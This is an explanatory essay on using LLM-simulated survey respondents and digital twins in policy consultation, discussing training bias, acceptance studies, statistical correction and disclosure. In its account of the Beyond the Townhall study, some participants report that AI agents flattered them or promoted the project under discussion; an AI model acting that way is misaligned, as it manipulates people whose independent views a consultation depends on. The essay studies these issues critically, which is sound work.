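Here k is how strongly training pulls the simulated result toward the view it built in, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose real support is 40% and k is 0.4. A developer whose training built in full support for remembering would get 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 100% = 64% support. A rival whose training built in full opposition would get 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 0% = 24%. Each would find that a clear majority of the same public shared its view. If each then trained its next model to hold that view, the next simulation would again show a majority for it.

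The value of k is invented, and the real pull probably varies from question to question. But there is good evidence that the pull exists, since Taubenfeld and colleagues shifted the views of simulated partisans just by training their model to favour a position.

A simulated public's approval isn't independent of the person seeking it. A mayor who wrote the residents' letters of support himself couldn't cite them as a mandate, even if he had honestly tried to imagine what the residents thought. A perfect simulation would avoid the bias, since k would be 0, but it still wouldn't give the developer the authority that a real vote might have.

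Using another company's model would help somewhat, because the developer wouldn't have chosen how it was trained. But companies train on much of the same text and often want similar behaviour from their chatbots, so their models may make the same errors, as they did in the Shin-Kori replay. A developer could also use a base model, although it would still reflect the views common in its training text.

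Developers already replace people with models in related ways. Agnew and colleagues reviewed several proposals, including Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. In this method, a model uses a written list of principles to judge which answers are less harmful, which reduces the need for human ratings. The model applies the principles without any claim that a public chose them. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The group was small and entirely American, but its members could suggest principles that Anthropic hadn't thought of.

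There seems to be no published case of a developer using a simulated public's approval to justify its model's values. A developer could easily do this without announcing it, however, since it already has the model and can run the survey in an afternoon. The people least able to object would be those who don't use the chatbot but are mentioned in other people's conversations with it, such as a patient's violent husband or undocumented sister.

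### Would people accept it?

Perceived legitimacy matters in practice even though it doesn't settle who has the right to decide. Patients who think a rule is a sham may avoid the chatbot or lie to it.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested how Germans react to AI in public deliberation. They surveyed 1,850 people from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six of 12 tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as recruiting members, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. AI performed the task in three of the descriptions, chosen at random, and humans performed it in the other three. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the quality of the process, including whether it was fair, whether they trusted it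 and whether people like them could make their voices heard.

AI lowered people's interest in taking part by 0.30 points and their quality ratings by 0.29 points. These effects are clear but modest, at about 15% and 22% of a standard deviation. People were especially wary of using AI to summarise and organise arguments, which experts often consider its most promising use. They rated AI about the same as humans for checking facts.

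The penalty largely disappeared among people who saw AI as very beneficial, low-risk, or human-like. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that this could create a new divide, in which people who distrust AI stay away. For the health service, that could bias the result as well as reduce turnout, because patients who distrust AI are probably more likely to oppose letting a chatbot store their conversations.

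In every version of the experiment, real people would still have deliberated, with AI or humans running part of the process. The results therefore do not directly show how people would react if synthetic respondents replaced them. They might well react worse, since they would lose their say as well as a human moderator, but some might prefer not having to attend. Respondents also only read about the process. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that participants in an earlier study who used an AI mediator were more satisfied with it than with human mediators.

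Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct test by telling each of several randomly chosen groups of patients that the service had adopted the same storage rule after one of the following: a referendum, a citizens' assembly, an ordinary survey, a simulation, or no consultation. They could ask whether the service had the right to adopt the rule and whether patients should follow it. The most informative answers would come from patients who dislike the rule, because people accept almost any procedure that gives them what they want.

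The researchers would also have to explain clearly what a simulation is. If the description said only that "5,000 patients took part", acceptance might be high because respondents thought the patients were real. Readers of Heartland Forward's maternal health poll could easily have made the same mistake.

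## How can simulation support a real consultation?

The health service could leave the decision about storage to real patients and use simulation only to help consult them. Synthetic patients might help it choose questions, find objections it has overlooked, or get a more precise result from a small survey. Errors in the simulation would then do less harm, provided the service can detect them from real patients' answers.

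### Choosing the questions

The service has forty draft rules, but few patients will answer forty questions. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* tests whether simulation can help shorten such a list. The researchers used an annual survey of Baltimore and the neighbouring county. They built synthetic respondents from the profiles of 1,271 people who took part in 2025 and their answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new to the 2026 survey. The researchers registered its answers as predictions before that survey began, so the model couldn't have seen the results.

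When 1,161 residents answered the same questions, ranking the questions by average answer gave a fairly similar order to the simulation's, with a Spearman correlation of 0.71. The correlation was higher (0.88) for differences between city and county residents, but only 0.31 for how much people disagreed overall and 0.08 for differences between conservatives and liberals. The last result is partly due to the questions, which were mostly about local matters such as shops and transport. Conservatives and liberals differed so little on them that even two random halves of the real sample ranked the differences quite differently.

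The simulated percentages were often badly wrong. Among synthetic respondents, 85% said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real people. Only 4% said they knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of residents. The researchers therefore recommend using simulation only to make a shortlist, then testing it with real people in interviews and a pilot survey. They did not check whether such a shortlist leads to a better questionnaire.

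The weak result on disagreement matters because the health service most needs to ask about the rules that divide patients. If it drops a rule from the survey because the synthetic patients all accept it, it won't find out whether real patients disagree. It could reduce this risk by putting back a few of the dropped rules, chosen at random.

Simulated answers can also help plan the size of a survey. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* uses them to check a questionnaire about disaster preparedness, for instance whether planned comparisons between groups will include enough people, and keeps them out of the final data. Flattening makes this risky too, because it lowers the variance of the answers, and the sample needed for a given margin of error is proportional to that variance. In the earlier example of patients with a long-term illness, the simulated variance was about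 a fifth of the real variance, so a service that relied on it would recruit about a fifth of the patients it needed.

### Finding out what people need to know

Synthetic patients could also suggest questions that a draft consultation document should answer, as the invented stakeholders did for the student assembly. But a simulation might produce fifty such questions, and staff would still need to know which ones matter to patients.

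In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) show how real people can provide this information. They asked 200 paid online workers, mostly in Britain, to imagine being citizens of a fictional city voting on a street redesign. The plan, based on a real project in Lausanne, Switzerland, added bike lanes, greenery and benches and removed parking spaces. Half the participants read about it on a page with pictures, and half watched narrated 360-degree videos containing the same facts.

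Participants could then talk to two AI agents. Flo answered factual questions from a prepared set of facts, and Gustavo encouraged participants to think about trade-offs and other people's views. This is the reverse of a silicon sample, because participants asked the questions and the model answered.

The briefing followed the city's documents, which covered neither the cost nor the construction time. Of the participants, 36% asked Flo about the cost and 15% asked how long the work would take. Hausladen and colleagues point out that a simulated audience could have suggested both questions, but couldn't have shown how many people needed to ask them. A city needs that number to judge how serious the omission is.

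The form of the briefing also affected the conversations. When participants discussed the benefits with Gustavo, 63% of those who had watched the videos named someone who would benefit, compared with 44% of those who had read the page. Some participants complained that the agents flattered them or promoted the project. A service that lets patients question a chatbot about storage should therefore test both the briefing and the chatbot, since either could influence patients' answers.

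At least 95% of both groups approved the redesign, but newspaper readers' comments on the real project were mostly hostile. People who write comments aren't a representative sample either, but some of them may have stood to lose a parking space. Real people's answers can therefore also be misleading if the decision doesn't affect them.

### Correcting a simulation with real answers

If the service has some real answers, it can use them to correct a simulation. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It treats the model as a possibly biased predictor and uses a small human sample to estimate the bias:

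estimate = average simulated answer + average (human answer − simulated answer) among people for whom both exist

Suppose the service builds digital twins of 10,000 patients, and 70% of the twins support storage. It also asks 200 randomly chosen patients, and 58% of them support storage, compared with 69% of their twins. The simulated figure is 11 points too high for these patients, so the corrected estimate for all patients is 70% + (58% − 69%) = 59%.

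We can write the same sum as 58% + (70% − 69%), which shows what the simulation contributes. The service starts with the human result and adds one point because, judging by the twins, the 200 patients appear slightly less supportive than patients in general. Perhaps the sample included a few too many young people. The twins' overall level of support doesn't affect the estimate. If it had been 90% among all patients and 89% among the 200, the estimate would still be 59%.

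If the twins are poor predictors, even this small adjustment may add more noise than information. A later version of the method therefore gives it a weight:

estimate = human average + w × (simulated average for everyone − simulated average for the people asked)

With w = 0 the service ignores the simulation, and with w = 1 it uses the original formula. The best value of w depends on r, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. If r is 0.5 in this example, w should be about 0.5, and the estimate becomes 58.5%.

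The correlation also determines how much precision the service gains. With the best weight and a very large number of simulated answers, the twins account for a share r² of the variation in people's answers, leaving 1 − r² as a source of sampling error. The sample is then as informative as a larger one without a simulation:

equivalent number of people = number of people asked ÷ (1 − r²)

If the correlation r is 0.5, 200 patients give the same precision as about 267 (200 ÷ 0.75), and the margin of error falls from about 6.8 to 5.9 points. The table shows the results for other correlations.

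| Correlation between people and twins | What 200 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.35 | 228 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

In Peng and colleagues' study, the digital twins' answers had a correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they simulated. Adding twins like these to a sample of 200 patients would be equivalent to surveying eight more patients, and it would be much easier to telephone those eight.

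### What the correction can't fix

The method depends above all on the 200 people coming from the population the service wants to know about. They should be a random sample, or one that the service can reweight because it knows each person's chance of selection. Suppose the service recruits them through its app, which half of patients use. If 70% of app users and 40% of other patients support storage, the true figure is 55%, but the human sample will show about 70%. The correction will move the simulation's estimate towards that wrong figure. Adding a million twins would not help, because the human sample would still include no patients who don't use the app.

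The method also helps little with small groups. Even a random sample of 200 patients will include only about four undocumented migrants, too few to correct their figure separately.

The twins of the 200 must also come from the same model, prompt and settings as all the other twins, or their errors may differ. The service must not train the model on the answers it uses for the correction. A model that has memorised those answers will reproduce them almost perfectly, so the measured bias will be close to zero even if the model is wrong about everyone else.

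### How well does it work?

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* tested the correction on three quantities: how many calories Americans eat in a day, whether they think they live better than their parents did, and how well they think Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The researchers used four fairly small models and several ways of prompting or fine-tuning them. They measured bias as the estimate's percentage deviation from the full survey's result.

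Without correction, the average bias of the simulation methods ranged from 35% to 86%. Correction with 100 human answers and the best weight reduced it to between 2.8% and 5.4%. Most of this improvement came from the human answers, because the simulations' weight in the final estimates averaged only 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court.

The gain over using the human answers alone was much smaller, from 1% to 14%, so 100 people plus a simulation gave estimates as precise as 101 to 114 people would alone. The unweighted formula made the estimates less precise than the human answers alone, by about a third or more on average. An operator who simply adds the average difference, as in the 59% example, can therefore lose precision by including the simulation.

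The researchers also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning a model and correcting it. Bias was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more for fine-tuning tended to improve precision but increased bias. They recommend reserving most of the human answers for correction.

When they applied the correction for the whole population to a fine-tuned model's calorie estimates for subgroups, bias fell in six of seven groups, including Mexican Americans (from 7.8% to 4.8%), but rose among women (from 4.6% to 7.3%). So a correction that improves the overall estimate can make the estimate for half the population worse.

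In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared prompting, correction and fine-tuning using an even smaller pilot. They used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 on a scale from 1 to 4. They treated 74 of these people as the pilot and tried to reproduce the answers of the other 1,392.

On average, real people rated the false claims 2.04 and the true ones 3.13. The table shows how correction changed the results of two of the prompting methods.

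| | False claims, before → after | True claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All claims in one prompt, no examples | 1.77 → 2.12 | 3.45 → 3.08 |
| One claim per prompt, with examples from the pilot | 2.02 → 2.11 | 3.13 → 3.07 |

Correction clearly helped the first method, which was far off, but slightly harmed the second, which was already almost exactly right. After correction, all four prompting methods gave nearly the same figures, probably because these were close to the pilot's own averages. Correction had replaced the simulations' errors with the sampling error of 74 people. It is still usually worthwhile, because an operator without the full survey can't tell which simulation is already right.

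Fine-tuning gave mixed results. Choi and colleagues scored each simulation on how well it reproduced the relationships between people's characteristics, such as age or scepticism, and their ability to tell true claims from false ones. A perfect score was 1. One fine-tuned model scored 0.85, but another, which differed only in how it produced its answers, scored 0.60. Asking about one claim at a time, without using the pilot, scored 0.80, too close to 0.85 to show reliably which approach was better. Each result comes from a single pilot and a single training run.

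The best model's score fell to 0.40 among conservatives. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 215 of them, which gives a plausible range of 0 to 0.65. But a service that checked only the overall score would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

In the experiment, correcting the weaker fine-tuned model with the same answers used to train it barely changed its estimate. The model put the average rating of false claims at 1.57 before correction and 1.58 after, while the real average was 2.04.

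### Conditions for using simulations in policy

Statistical correction can't settle who should control a simulation or what it should be used for. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that even an accurate simulation can be dangerous. A model of how immigrants respond to public services could help a government design better support or plan deportations. A minister who wanted to keep undocumented migrants away from the health service's clinics could use an accurate simulation to choose rules that would deter them.

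They propose three preconditions:

- **Don't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral.** Such simulations shouldn't play a significant role in policy unless the developers have checked them against what the communities themselves report, calibrated them with data from a process the communities took part in, and disclosed the differences they can't capture. If the developers can't do this, they should leave the group out, and the policy record should say so prominently.
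- **Don't simulate people without their participation.** Affected people should help to choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model. They should later receive the results in plain language and have a formal opportunity to dispute the interpretation.
- **Don't simulate without accountability.** The official record should name who made each important choice. Whoever commissions the simulation shouldn't control its validation, and affected people need a defined way to challenge how officials use it.

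Involving patients in designing the simulation could change the result as well as make the process fairer. Staff might ask only whether patients accept having their conversations stored for one year or five. A patient who shares a phone with her husband could tell them that she mainly needs a way to delete a conversation immediately. If she sees the simulation only after staff have run it, her point may come too late to affect the options.

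Luo and colleagues would count any divergence between a simulation and a community's own account as a failure of the model. This seems right for experiences and opinions but too strict for behaviour, since people can be wrong about what they will do. Their conditions are also demanding, because an organisation that can involve undocumented migrants in designing and validating a simulation could probably just ask them about the rule. But this is also an advantage, since it makes it hard to use simulation as an excuse for not contacting people.

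*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for political parties that want to simulate focus groups. Under these rules, a party should first ask what the group is for. If it wants to observe how people form opinions and identities by talking to each other, it should use real people, however low the stakes. If it only wants to compare messages or options, whether it can use a simulation depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how firmly real data about voters support the simulation.

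Generic synthetic voters may be good enough for a low-stakes internal exercise, but the party needs better data as the risk rises. At the highest stakes, a simulation may help the party decide what to test, but the party must still test a message on real people before using it. By this standard, the health service could use synthetic patients to compare early drafts of a deletion notice, but it would have to bring real patients together to understand why they fear storage.

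Novelli and colleagues also warn about "results shopping", in which someone commissions simulations until one gives the preferred answer. Suppose each version of a simulation has a 10% chance of wrongly showing majority support for storage. If the errors are independent, someone who tries 20 versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one that wrongly shows a majority. People can abuse real focus groups in the same way, and parties sometimes leak their findings selectively, but running 20 focus groups takes months.

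### What to disclose

Readers can judge a simulation only if they know how the operator made it. Luo and colleagues want developers to publish a report on who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and who should interpret the results. Developers should update the report with the simulation's later uses, including failures. *What is “Synthetic Sample”*, by the commercial research agency Verian, argues that nobody can assess a finding's reliability without the model's identity, the prompt versions, the dates, and tests of how much the result changes under different settings. The operator should also disclose every version it ran, to prevent it from reporting only the results it prefers.

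Professional codes already require some of this for ordinary surveys. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) revised its code in 2021, a year before Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling. The code requires researchers to disclose, among other things, who paid for a study, how they worded the questions, which population they studied and how they selected the respondents. Researchers who honestly described their selection method would reveal that a silicon sample contains no human respondents. But the disclosure list was written for surveys of people, so it doesn't cover a model's version or its prompt. ESOMAR, an international association for market research, published 20 questions in 2024 to help buyers examine AI-based services. These are more useful to a client choosing a supplier than to a member of the public reading the results.

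The health service should also put the number of real people next to the main result, rather than leaving the disclosure to a note at the end, as Heartland Forward did. It could write, "We asked 200 patients, and 58% supported storage. After adjustment with a simulation, our estimate is 59%." It shouldn't claim a sample of 10,200, or even 267, because 267 describes statistical precision and the service asked only 200 patients.

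### When a supplement becomes a replacement

A service could start with a careful combination of human and simulated answers and gradually stop asking people. Suppose its first study shows that the twins overstate support for storage by 11 points. When it later asks about training chatbots on conversations, it might simulate patients again and subtract 11 points instead of paying for a survey. But that correction applies only to the storage question and the model that answered it. On the new question, the twins might understate support or be off by 30 points.

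More accurate simulations would make it more tempting to conduct fewer interviews. To match the precision of 1,000 interviews without simulation, the service needs 750 if the correlation between simulated and real answers is 0.5, but only 190 if it is 0.9. If blind patients are 2% of the sample, cutting it from 1,000 to 190 reduces their number from 20 to about four. The overall estimate would be as precise as before, but far fewer people could say that the survey asks the wrong question. The service could avoid part of this loss by using the savings to interview more people from small groups.

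Novelli and colleagues worry that parties will lose the skill of running and interpreting real focus groups if they routinely rely on simulation. This would also make errors harder to notice, because a researcher who has mostly read synthetic transcripts may accept an implausible answer that someone who has spent years listening to patients might recognise. Luo and colleagues describe a similar problem with official records, where later models may use an imperfect simulated result as if it were an established baseline.

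The service can make this drift less likely by setting a minimum number of real respondents for each new question before it runs any simulation, and by publishing the human result separately. It could also choose a few of its rules at random each year and hold a full consultation on them without simulation. This would keep its staff in practice and show whether the simulations had led it to overlook anything. An outside body should hold the service to these commitments, because the managers who set the minimum will face pressure to lower it when the budget is tight.
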